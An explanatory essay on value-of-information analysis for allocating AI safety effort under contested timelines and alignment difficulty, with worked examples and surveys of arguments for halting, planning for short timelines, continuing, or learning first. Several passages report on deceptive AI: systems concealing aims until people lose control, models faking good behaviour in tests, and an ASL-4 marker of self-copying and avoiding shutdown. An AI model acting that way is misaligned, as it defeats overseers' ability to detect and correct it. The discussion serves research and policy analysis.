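# Value of information and trigger-based strategies for contested AI risk estimates

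## What information is worth before a decision

The value of information is the expected gain from making a decision after learning something rather than before. The concept comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, and analysts use it to decide whether a drug trial, a market survey or a quality check on a batch of parts is worth its price. In AI safety, it applies to how researchers, funders and governments divide limited people and money among work that produces results soon, work that takes many years to do so, and finding out which of the two is needed.

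Near-term work here means work that aims at transformative AI arriving soon and produces results within about three years, such as building safeguards for systems that resemble today's. Long-horizon work, such as founding a research field and training people to work in it, needs five years or more. The third option is to reduce the uncertainty itself by forecasting, measuring what current systems can do, and testing whether safety methods keep working as systems grow more capable. This research takes time that researchers could otherwise spend building safeguards.

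Informed people disagree widely about the facts that would settle the choice, and also about what to do in the meantime. Some would act on their best present estimate, while others would learn more first. Other options are to divide effort across the scenarios, or to commit in stages and change course when a trigger occurs. A trigger is an observation specified in advance, together with the change of action it calls for. Anyone who prefers one of these options has a view, usually unstated, about how much further information would be worth.

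### Timelines and alignment difficulty

Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI transforms the world on a scale comparable, say, to the industrial revolution. A careful estimate spreads probability over many dates rather than naming a single year. For example, a person might have a credence (the probability they assign to a claim) of 20% in transformative AI within three years and 60% within fifteen. Two people can watch the same systems improve and still hold different timelines because they disagree about how the trend will continue, expect different bottlenecks in computing power and business adoption, or define "transformative" differently. Timelines matter for allocating resources because they determine how long a piece of work has to produce results. A research field that takes eight years to mature is of little help if the decisive systems arrive in three, and a safeguard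 for this year's models may have no use in twenty.

Alignment difficulty is the amount of work it takes before advanced AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They adjust a very large set of numbers until the system's outputs score well on examples and feedback, and then they test the result. It is hard to judge whether the system will also behave as intended in situations that neither training nor testing covered. If alignment is easy, present methods and careful testing would be nearly enough, and the main task would be to get every developer to apply them. If it is harder, researchers would have to invent new methods. If it is more than anyone can do, effort would be better spent on not building such systems. The seriousness of the problem also depends on timelines, since ten years of needed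 research is a bigger obstacle when there are only three years to do it.

### The definition and the formulas

The writer Vaniver, in an introduction for general readers, describes the value of information as how much answering a question allows a decision-maker to improve a decision. An earlier measure of information, developed by communication engineers, depends only on how probable the possible messages are. The engineer Ronald Howard objected to it in 1966, in a passage that Marschak (1969) quotes at length in *Economics of Information Systems*. Howard pointed out that if losing one's savings in the stock market and eating whale steak for dinner are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information on this measure, though the two are plainly not equivalent to a person with a decision to make. A theory of what information is worth has to include the consequences of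 being right or wrong as well as the probabilities.

Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) gave the formulas that decision analysts still use. The inputs are a list of acts a, a list of possible states of the world s, a probability P(s) for each state, and a payoff u(a, s) for taking act a when the true state is s. The analysis can rank only the acts on the list. Raiffa and Schlaifer acknowledged that drawing up the list relies on intuition, and they did not expect calculation to find the best of all possible acts.

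Without further information, the decision-maker works out the average payoff of each act over the states and takes the act with the highest average. Now suppose an ideal experiment would reveal the true state. The decision-maker would then take whichever act is best in that state. Nobody knows beforehand what the experiment will reveal, so its worth in advance is again an average over the states, less what the decision-maker could have had anyway:

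value of perfect information = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

The two terms differ only in the order of averaging and choosing. The decision-maker chooses after learning the state in the first term and before learning it in the second.

Raiffa and Schlaifer showed that the value of perfect information also equals the average regret, which they called opportunity loss, of the act the decision-maker would have taken without the information. The regret in each state is the best available payoff minus the payoff of that act. People often find regrets easier to estimate than payoffs, because whatever is common to all the acts cancels out.

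Real studies do not reveal the truth outright. They yield an imperfect signal, an observation that is only sometimes right. Write k for a possible reading of the signal and P(k | s) for the chance of that reading when s is the true state. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the revised probability of each state, P(s | k) = P(s) · P(k | s) / P(k). The decision-maker picks the best act for each reading, and the value of the signal is the average over readings, less the uninformed payoff:

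value of a signal = Σₖ P(k) · maxₐ Σₛ P(s | k) · u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

A study's net gain is the expected value of its information minus its expected cost. Raiffa and Schlaifer proved that choosing the study with the largest net gain is equivalent to maximising overall expected payoff, provided that payoffs and study costs can be added in a common unit.

### Two programmes and one signal

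Suppose a funder has to choose between a near-term programme and a long-horizon programme, has a credence of 0.4 in short timelines, and expects these payoffs, in arbitrary units of benefit:

| | Timelines short (0.4) | Timelines long (0.6) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term programme | 10 | 3 | 5.8 |
| Long-horizon programme | 2 | 12 | 8.0 |

The near-term programme is still worth a little if timelines are long, since some of its results carry over. The long-horizon programme achieves little if timelines are short, because the work is unfinished when it is needed. Given its present beliefs, the funder should choose the long-horizon programme, which has an expected value of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 12 = 8.0, compared with 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8 for the near-term programme.

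With perfect information, the funder would run the near-term programme if timelines are short, for a payoff of 10, and the long-horizon programme if they are long, for a payoff of 12. The expected payoff rises to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 12 = 11.2, so perfect information is worth 3.2. This equals the expected regret of the funder's uninformed choice, which falls 8 short of the best available payoff if timelines are short and 0 short if they are long (0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 0 = 3.2).

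If the funder instead of certainty gets a signal that is right 80% of the time in either state, the probability of a "short" reading is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, and the probability of a "long" reading is 0.56. A "short" reading raises the funder's credence in short timelines from 40% to 0.32 / 0.44, or about 73%, and a "long" reading lowers it to 0.08 / 0.56, or about 14%. The table below shows each payoff multiplied by the probability that the state and the reading occur together, so each row adds up to the programme's expected payoff.

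| | Signal reads "short" | Signal reads "long" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term programme | 3.56 | 2.24 | 5.8 |
| Long-horizon programme | 2.08 | 5.92 | 8.0 |

A funder who waits for the signal can choose the larger entry in each column, for a total of 3.56 + 5.92 = 9.48. The signal is therefore worth 1.48, a little under half the value of certainty. The same calculation would work for alignment difficulty, with "easy" and "hard" as the two states and programmes suited to each.

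### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal reasoner

The second table also illustrates the idea behind a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out Good's answer step by step. Someone who chooses without looking at the signal has to take a single row of the table and accept both its entries, while someone who looks first may take a different row in each column. The second person can still take the same row in both columns, so they can't expect to do worse than the first. In general, the sum of each column's largest entry is at least as great as the largest row sum, however many acts and readings there are. The two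 are equal when one act is best whatever the signal reads, and otherwise the informed choice is strictly better.

Good was not the first to reach this result. Torsell traces versions of it to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* of 1954, and Raiffa and Schlaifer. Several people reached it separately, which is some reassurance about the mathematics, but it is doubtful whether the theorem's conditions hold for AI risk.

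One condition is that the information is free, meaning that getting it involves no expense, delay or anything else the decision-maker would count against it. Another is that finding out doesn't change the states or payoffs. A published finding that transformative AI is close might lead companies to hurry, which would change how soon it arrives. The online essay *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* goes further, arguing that the conclusion is false in general and that the proof works only because of its assumptions. Those assumptions seem harmless for a funder who reads a report in private and then picks a programme, but much less so for a study whose results every AI developer will read.

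The theorem also assumes an ideal Bayesian, who revises every credence by Bayes' rule and then takes the act with the highest expected payoff. It doesn't cover people who give a signal more weight than it deserves. Suppose the funder in the example buys a signal that is right only 60% of the time and does whatever it indicates. The expected payoff is 7.76, lower than the 8.0 available without a signal. An ideal Bayesian would have kept the original decision after seeing the same signal and lost nothing.

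### Information that could change the decision

A hospital that would treat a patient the same way whatever a test showed has no medical reason to run the test, however uncertain the diagnosis is. Of the two programmes, the near-term one is better if the funder's credence in short timelines is above 9/17, or about 53%, and the long-horizon one is better if it is below that. The 80% signal has value to a funder who starts at 40% because a reading of "short" raises their credence to 73%, which changes their decision.

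Funders who start elsewhere will value the same signal differently, even if they agree on every payoff:

| Credence in short timelines | Best choice without information | Value of perfect information | Value of the 80% signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | long-horizon | 0.8 | 0 |
| 25% | long-horizon | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| 40% | long-horizon | 3.2 | 1.48 |
| 53% | nearly a tie | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 70% | near-term | 2.7 | 1.04 |
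| 90% | near-term | 0.9 | 0 |

Information is worth most to a funder who sees the two programmes as nearly tied, and its value falls as the funder favours either one more strongly. Below a credence of about 22% or above about 82%, neither reading of the 80% signal would change the funder's choice, so the signal is worth nothing. People who disagree about timelines can therefore also disagree about whether timelines are worth studying. Someone who is fairly sure that timelines are short and someone who is fairly sure that they are long may both decline to pay for the same forecasting study, each correctly given their own beliefs, even though the study might be what a third party needs to judge between them.

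Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor guide to where research is needed. If the long-horizon programme yielded 11 in the short case instead of 2, it would be the better choice in both states. The funder would be just as unsure about timelines, but resolving that uncertainty would be worth nothing because the funder would choose the same programme either way.

### How accurate the signal has to be

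Let q be the probability that the signal is right, the same in both states. A funder who follows the signal can expect 2.6 + 8.6q, and one who ignores it can expect 8.0. The two are equal when q is about 0.63. A less accurate signal is worth nothing, because the funder would stay with the long-horizon programme whatever the signal showed. Above that point, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.086, so a 70% signal is worth 0.62, a 90% signal is worth 2.34, and a perfect signal is worth 3.2.

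Marschak proved that this shape is general for choices between two acts on a two-way signal with equal error rates. The signal's value is zero until its accuracy reaches a bound, then rises in a straight line. Multiplying the regret in each state by that state's probability gives two products, and the bound is the larger product divided by their sum. The more unequal the products, the more accurate a signal must be to be worth acting on. In the example the products are 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 for the short case and 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 for the long case, so the bound is 5.4 / 8.6, the 63% found above.

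The two kinds of error can differ in frequency and, by Marschak's formula, in how much they reduce a signal's value. In the example, each percentage-point increase in the rate of false "short" readings when timelines are long lowers the value by 0.054, while the same increase in false "long" readings when timelines are short lowers it by 0.032. A signal that is right 70% of the time in the short case and 90% in the long case is worth 1.70. With those rates reversed, it is worth 1.26. A signal that is right 80% of the time in both cases is worth 1.48, although all three have the same average accuracy. Two forecasting methods with the same headline score can therefore differ considerably in value to a particular funder.

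Because of the flat stretch, a small programme of forecasting research could be a poor investment even if a larger one would be worthwhile. In the example, the work that lifts a signal from a coin toss to 62% accuracy has no value unless more work follows. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that the first bit of research on an uncertain question need not be the most valuable. Whitmeyer's *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) starts from this observation. It adds that returns diminish throughout under one natural measure of the amount of information but almost never do under another. Whether a modest study is worth funding can therefore depend on how its accuracy grows with its budget, which the funder would have to find out for forecasting in particular.

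The sharp cut-off also depends on there being only two options. Marschak contrasts this with a farmer who divides land between a crop that does well in wet weather and one that does well in dry weather, with diminishing returns on each. Even a slightly informative forecast has some value to this farmer, who can shift a few acres in response, but the value is small. In Marschak's numerical example, a forecast that is right 60% of the time captures 4% of the gain from a perfect one, and a forecast that is right 80% of the time captures 36%.

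### When the signal comes late

So far the example has assumed that the signal arrives before either programme has to start. If the study instead takes a year or two and timelines are short, much of the time for near-term work will have passed by the time the results arrive, so the near-term programme's payoff falls from 10 to 5. The other payoffs stay the same, assuming that a delay of this length matters little to long-horizon work.

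After a reading of "short", the funder's credence in short timelines is 73%, as before. The near-term programme is now worth 0.73 × 5 + 0.27 × 3, or about 4.5, and the long-horizon programme is worth 0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 12, or about 4.7. The long-horizon programme is therefore better even after a reading of "short", and its advantage is larger after a reading of "long". The funder would choose it either way, so the 80% signal is worth nothing, even though it is as accurate as it was and the funder learns just as much from it.

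By Marschak's rule, a signal must now be 82% accurate to have any value, up from 63%, because delay has cut the regret in the short case from 8 to 3. Perfect information would now be worth 1.2, compared with 3.2 if it had been prompt. The 80% signal loses value gradually, by 0.32 for each unit that delay takes off the near-term programme's payoff in the short case, and is worth nothing once that payoff falls to about 5.4.

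A funder may therefore have to choose between a quick study and a good one. Marschak examined this tradeoff for information systems in general and found that neither speed nor quality always matters more. A detailed survey that is two years old can be worth more than a cruder one from today. In the example, a late signal that is right 95% of the time is worth 0.87, while a prompt signal that is right 70% of the time is worth 0.62. But a prompt signal that is right 80% of the time is worth 1.48, which is more than a late signal that is always right.

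Questions about timing differ from others in that a late answer does harm only if timelines are short, which is when the funder most needs it. If timelines are long, there is usually time for a slow study, and its answer will mostly confirm the choice the funder had already made.

### What the study costs

A study is worth doing only if it costs less than its signal is worth. Raiffa and Schlaifer used the value of perfect information as a ceiling on that worth, because it is much easier to calculate than the value of any particular study. No study can be worth more than certainty, so in the original example, with a prompt signal, a funder can reject any proposal that costs more than 3.2, however accurate it would be. The ceiling falls as the funder learns more. Once the funder has the 80% signal, the remaining expected regret is 3.2 − 1.48 = 1.72, and no follow-up study can be worth more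 than that.

The comparison requires the payoff from a decision and the loss from further study to be in the same unit, which need not be money. Raiffa and Schlaifer illustrate this with a clinic director deciding whether to adopt a new drug. The payoff is the number of patients cured after the decision, and the loss from further testing is its effect on the number cured among the patients in the trial. For AI safety the natural unit is the other work the same people could have done. If either programme's payoff falls in proportion to the effort taken from it, the funder in the example could use up to about 16% of available effort on a prompt 80% signal before the study lowered the expected payoff, and up to about 29% on perfect information. A study that used a fifth of the effort to reach 80% accuracy would reduce the expected payoff to about 7.6, so the funder would do better to start the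 long-horizon programme straight away.

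## The case for acting on present beliefs

Many people who worry about AI think that decisive evidence about the danger may come only from systems that are already dangerous, when few responses remain. Others see no reason to wait because they find the case for a coming catastrophe too weak to justify drastic measures. These views lead to policies ranging from a worldwide halt to continuing without special restrictions, but their supporters agree that the choice should not wait for more study.

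### No fire alarm

The best-known statement of the argument from late evidence is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was responding to the suggestion that AGI was too distant for safety research to be productive yet, and that researchers could wait until it was closer.

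The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students on their own responded 75% of the time, and students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back more from fear of looking foolish than from doubt about the fire. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He predicted that no sign of AGI would work this way until AGI was running.

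One reason to act on present beliefs is that even inventors misjudge how close they are to success. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Anyone outside the leading project knows less than Wright and Fermi did. Milestones can also be interpreted in more than one way. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but mostly that a machine could win at chess with methods that did not carry over to other tasks. Sceptics can argue that the methods behind any later milestone will not carry over either.

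A reader of the essay compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. The expected number of further rolls is twenty at the start and still twenty just before the one comes up, so even a forecaster who understood the die perfectly would give no warning of the final roll.

Part of Yudkowsky's prediction has held up. In his essay, he imagined sceptics in the last years before AGI objecting that no AI could hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now can, and informed people still disagree about timelines. This pattern motivated one proposal to apply past triggers retroactively. But the argument concerns signs that would convince everybody, and a single funder or government can change course without universal agreement. The argument also supports some actions better than others. Yudkowsky used it to urge researchers to start work on alignment, and they would lose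 little by doing so if AGI turns out to be distant. A worldwide halt would sacrifice far more, and the case for it needs further premises.

### A treaty that rests on uncertainty

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares supplied those premises in their 2025 book on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. ASI is AI that surpasses people at all mental tasks. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) divides the book's argument into four claims: developers can reach ASI with current techniques, the result would not be aligned with human survival, it would overpower human oversight, and the first such failure would be final. Part of the last claim is that a misaligned system would conceal its aims until people had already lost control.

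If that is right, tests on weaker systems cannot settle the question, because those systems could not take over even if they tried. The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares this with the Mars Observer probe, which NASA launched in September 1992. Controllers lost contact after 330 days, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit, and nobody could reach it to repair it. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidizer leaked through a valve during the long flight and exploded when the engine restarted.

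A smaller accident might still alert people in time. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it in *Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to the book. They argue that people would learn little about superintelligence from an AI weak enough to cause a survivable disaster, and that AI companies could present the disaster as a reason to build more capable defensive systems. They add that the COVID pandemic did not lead governments to ban the riskiest virus research. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* examines possible AI-caused pandemics, military incidents and cyberattacks, and also finds it plausible that none would produce an adequate response. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* is more hopeful. It argues that AI abilities have developed unevenly and that a slower transition now looks possible, which leaves more room for public failures that people survive.

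Yudkowsky and Soares also published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which proposes stopping well short of the danger because no one knows where it begins. Article I forbids work that materially advances toward artificial superintelligence (ASI), "due to the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI". The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the individual calculations in training) and require governments to report runs above 10²². It would require international monitoring of any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would also restrict research into better training methods. Yudkowsky and Soares considered smaller first steps that would keep a later halt possible, but advised against them: "we are not confident the situation will get much clearer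 before it's too late".

MIRI's technical governance team makes a similar proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) and explains why pausing later would be harder. Researchers cannot reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous abilities. Once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments must control its use as well as further training. While governments wait, chips spread and states may build secret facilities.

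Training methods improve too. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen roughly threefold each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²² in three years, and inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters. A single invention can also reduce the computation needed without warning. The gain from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, equalled about two years of such progress.

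Scher and colleagues regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable, so readers need not share the book's near-certainty of doom to accept their argument. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against much less likely and less harmful events. Someone nearly certain of doom has little reason to wait for a study, but at 10%, the case for acting immediately depends on how much worse extinction is than an unnecessary halt.

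### Planning around short timelines

Others think transformative AI is already likely enough within a few years to plan around, but would not necessarily stop AI development. Scher and colleagues, who do want a halt, give reasons to expect it soon. AI went from failing to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions in three years, and they write that "another few years of such progress might well push capabilities well beyond human level". They also expect AI to speed up its own development. They cite independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research fall between 2028 and 2033, and they think ASI could follow within months or a couple of years.

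Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a similar reason in an older interview quoted in *The Problem*: "I'm a believer in exponentials." He thought a level of ability Anthropic calls ASL-4 could arrive "anywhere from 2025 to 2028". One marker Anthropic has associated with that level is an AI that can copy itself, gather resources and indefinitely avoid being shut down.

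These forecasts extend recent trends, but they do not all support the same plan. In the two-programme example, the near-term programme is better for a funder whose credence in short timelines is above about 53%. At the end of 2026, a funder with a median date of 2028 is close to that figure if automated research quickly leads to wider change. A funder with a median of 2033 is probably well below it.

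However, the threshold depends on the payoffs. If near-term work were worth 20 rather than 10 when timelines are short, a credence of one third would be enough. A funder can therefore plan for short timelines without thinking them more likely than not, if preparation would make a large enough difference. Toby Ord also argues against waiting, but he favours dividing effort across scenarios.

### The low-risk case for carrying on

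Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that policymakers should not treat AI as a potentially uncontrollable superintelligence. They expect its effects to unfold over decades. In his slides on the paper, Narayanan sums up preparation for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track."

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They expect little danger mainly because organisations adopting an AI system require it to prove reliable at minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips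 as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI to detect deception, and add external safeguards. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to get past all of these measures. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a system's good behaviour in small matters is evidence of how it would behave in large ones.

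Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the argument that a 10% risk justifies a halt. Insurers can base probabilities on past accidents, and poker players can calculate them from the rules of the game. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no comparable basis, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

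Narayanan and Kapoor would fund research on risks, require developers to report harmful incidents, protect whistleblowers and strengthen society's defences, an approach they call resilience. They oppose limits on who may build or obtain powerful AI. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue that such limits tend to escalate. Nuclear controls could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, but AI has no such bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are at most months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of reach, governments would have to license models and restrict open releases. One cheaper training method could then defeat the system and leave society poorly defended. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience requires legislation, funding and coordination, which the US federal government has a poor record of providing.

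### The two costs of error

Barrett and colleagues set out the decision about the treaty in terms of what happens if governments get it wrong. If they wrongly refuse to sign, the result is human extinction. If they wrongly halt development, they give up economic, military, political, scientific and medical benefits, and may fall behind countries that do not comply. Planning around short timelines and carrying on as normal involve other pairs of errors:

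| Policy | Cost if the belief behind it is wrong | Cost of the opposite error, as supporters see it |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development | Lost benefits, possibly for decades | Human extinction |
| Plan around short timelines | Long-horizon work starts late | Safeguards are not ready when needed |
| Continue without special restrictions | A catastrophe that a halt might have prevented | Lost freedoms and benefits, concentrated power, weaker defences |

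Suppose, for illustration, that wrongly continuing causes a loss of 1,000 units and wrongly halting causes a loss of 10. Halting is the better choice if the probability of catastrophe is above 10/1,010, or about 1%. Someone who puts it at 10% should halt, and someone who puts it at 0.1% should continue. By Marschak's rule, a study with equal error rates would have to be more than 92% accurate to change the first person's choice and more than 91% accurate to change the second's. Both can reasonably decline to wait for a weaker study, so one will halt and the other will continue even though they agree on the losses.

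Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that delay does much more harm than advocates of a halt allow. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that success would raise this to 1,400 years, the life expectancy of someone whose yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, launching it now gives people a longer expected life than never launching it when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

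The calculation counts only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all future generations, which many people consider a large part of the loss. There are also options between now and never. When Bostrom allows safety to improve over time, the best policy is often to delay, usually by less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and progress on safety is slow.

Yudkowsky also calls "now or never" a false dichotomy in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* He adds that a misaligned superintelligence would kill the sick and dying people it was supposed to save, and that medical research and narrow AI tools could help them in the meantime. The argument about the sick is persuasive if catastrophe is almost certain, but much weaker at the 10% risk that Scher and colleagues consider sufficient for a halt.

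### If the belief is mistaken

The main objection to acting now is that a mistaken policy can be costly and hard to undo. Advocates of a halt reply that governments could lift it. Scher and colleagues suggest doing so once alignment research has succeeded for years, experts agree that its methods would work for ASI, and there are strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build ASI. The draft treaty also allows officials to adjust the training limits and make exceptions for uses such as medical technology. Barrett and colleagues note that refusing to sign is also reversible, since a country can sign later. Advocates answer that signing later helps only if it happens before someone builds ASI, and that verification becomes harder every year.

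This reply works well for the training limits but less well for enforcement. The draft permits military action against AI hardware as a last resort, and nobody can reverse the deaths or the wider war that might result. Lifting the halt also requires experts to agree, and if only ASI can provide the decisive test of an alignment method, they would have to agree without that test. The halt might then last much longer than its supporters intend. Barrett and colleagues observe that the book argues far less fully for two claims the decision needs: that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe, and that governments must adopt it now.

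In the two-programme example, a funder loses about as much by wrongly planning for short timelines as by wrongly planning for long ones. The funder can argue that the first mistake leaves time to start long-horizon work later, while the second may leave no time to do anything. The example leaves out this chance to recover, so it understates the case for near-term work.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions can also be hard to undo, because each new technology gives governments a reason to extend their powers. Their account of encryption's history is a partial counterexample, since court rulings and executive action later removed the US government's restrictions. They prefer measures that would help whatever AI turns out to be, and advise policymakers to be ready to change course. But they also cautiously favour open model releases, which they accept might make a superintelligence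 harder to control, and a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Changing course would also require policymakers to notice in time that AI was no longer developing as expected, and Yudkowsky's fire-alarm argument gives reason to doubt that they would.

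## The case for reducing the uncertainty first

A worldwide halt would be right if nobody can align superintelligence, and a very serious mistake if present methods are nearly enough. People who favour learning first therefore want to find out which is true before committing to either course. In the two-programme example, certainty about timelines was worth 3.2 to a funder who could otherwise expect 8.0. Certainty about alignment difficulty could be worth more, because it affects whether anyone should build the most powerful systems at all, while timelines mainly affect which safety work to do first. Most arguments for learning first are therefore about difficulty.

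### How researchers could measure the difficulty

One measure of alignment difficulty is the number of years developers would need to build AGI if they waited until they were more than 95% confident that it was safe, divided by the number of years they will take as things stand. If the ratio is 1.2, a project that would have taken ten years takes twelve. If it is 2, the project takes twenty years, and a developer who skips the safety work finishes a decade ahead of one who does it. Informed people's views imply ratios from about 1 to well over 2, and they have little direct evidence for any of these figures.

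Supporters of learning first think researchers could narrow this range without solving alignment. Theories that predict alignment will be very hard rely heavily on analogies, such as one with natural selection, which favoured reproduction but produced people who use contraception. Researchers could use these theories to make predictions about systems weaker than people, then test those predictions. If a theory predicts that a certain kind of training produces deceptive systems, researchers can train small models that way and look for deception, even if they don't know how to prevent it.

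Reducing the uncertainty would matter most if alignment turned out to be hard and timelines were short. There would then be no time to solve alignment, so the most useful work would be to discover this quickly and convince everyone else. Few governments would try to halt AI development for decades based on a guess, but they might if every major developer and rival government accepted the same evidence.

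### Whether a hard problem is also hard to recognise

This argument assumes that the difficulty of solving alignment is only weakly correlated with the difficulty of finding out how hard it is. One reason to think so is that a single clear demonstration can show that a method fails, whereas showing that it works requires ruling out failure in untested situations. If alignment is extremely hard, failures might also be easier to produce, or theorists might prove that a whole class of methods cannot succeed.

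In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment methods, divides alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means overseeing systems that are smarter than their overseers. Inner alignment means getting a system to behave well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well where nobody can check. He argues that both are manageable while people can read what a system does, see what is wrong, fix it and test again, but become hard once people can no longer tell good behaviour from bad. If he is right, alignment is hard largely because reliable evidence runs out, so solving it and getting evidence about it become harder together.

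Suppose a funder thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. Suppose also that studies of today's systems would give reassuring results 95% of the time if it is easy and 80% of the time if it is hard. The second figure is high because most of the dangerous faults would be hidden or would not have developed yet. A reassuring result then raises the funder's confidence that alignment is easy from 50% to only 54%, while an alarming result raises their confidence that it is hard from 50% to 80%. Such studies could change the mind of someone who plans to carry on, but they are of little use to someone who plans to halt unless reassured.

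Researchers have two ways to weaken the correlation. They can build model organisms, which are AI models with a planted fault, and check whether their methods find and remove it. Because they planted the fault, they know what the methods should find. They can also use interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. Hubinger argues that a more capable model can fake good behaviour more convincingly in tests, but that it has no obvious way of doing so without thinking about it, and researchers might be able to detect that thinking. Both approaches have limits, since planted faults may not resemble the ones that training produces in much stronger systems, and interpretability has to keep up with those systems.

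### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic made learning about alignment difficulty part of its strategy early on. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) set out a range from very easy to impossible and divided it into three scenarios:

| Scenario | What would be true | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques are already largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses, reduce present harms, perhaps help policymakers with wider risks |
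| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it | Identify the risks, then find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people | Collect evidence that safety techniques fail, and sound the alarm so that institutions prevent such systems |

Anthropic added that in a "near-pessimistic" case, society might put its effort into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime. The company gave no probabilities for the scenarios and called finding out which one holds a top priority. It expected to learn much of this from ordinary safety work, since techniques that kept failing would be evidence for the pessimistic scenario. To that extent, developers can reduce the uncertainty through the same work they would do on their present beliefs.

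Anthropic acknowledged a weakness in the plan. The most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists, and the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. A model that behaved well even in very hard tests, including ones that tempted it to misbehave, might be safe or only pretending to be. Anthropic thought that telling these cases apart would be very difficult with interpretability and almost impossible with other approaches, which is one reason it invested heavily in interpretability. It said developers should assume that they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have sufficient evidence that they are not.

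Gathering this kind of information can also cause harm. Anthropic argued that many of the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level, so it had to build such systems to study them. It accepted that this could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. Good's theorem assumes that gathering information has no downside, so it does not apply to a company that learns about AI risk by training leading models.

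### What the evidence looked like by 2026

Hubinger's essay of November 2025 began as a document for colleagues at Anthropic. It refers to a scale by Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher, on which alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, the Apollo programme, or solving P versus NP, an open problem about what computers can solve efficiently. Hubinger thought that most models at the time were fairly well aligned, but that there was still little evidence against the Apollo level.

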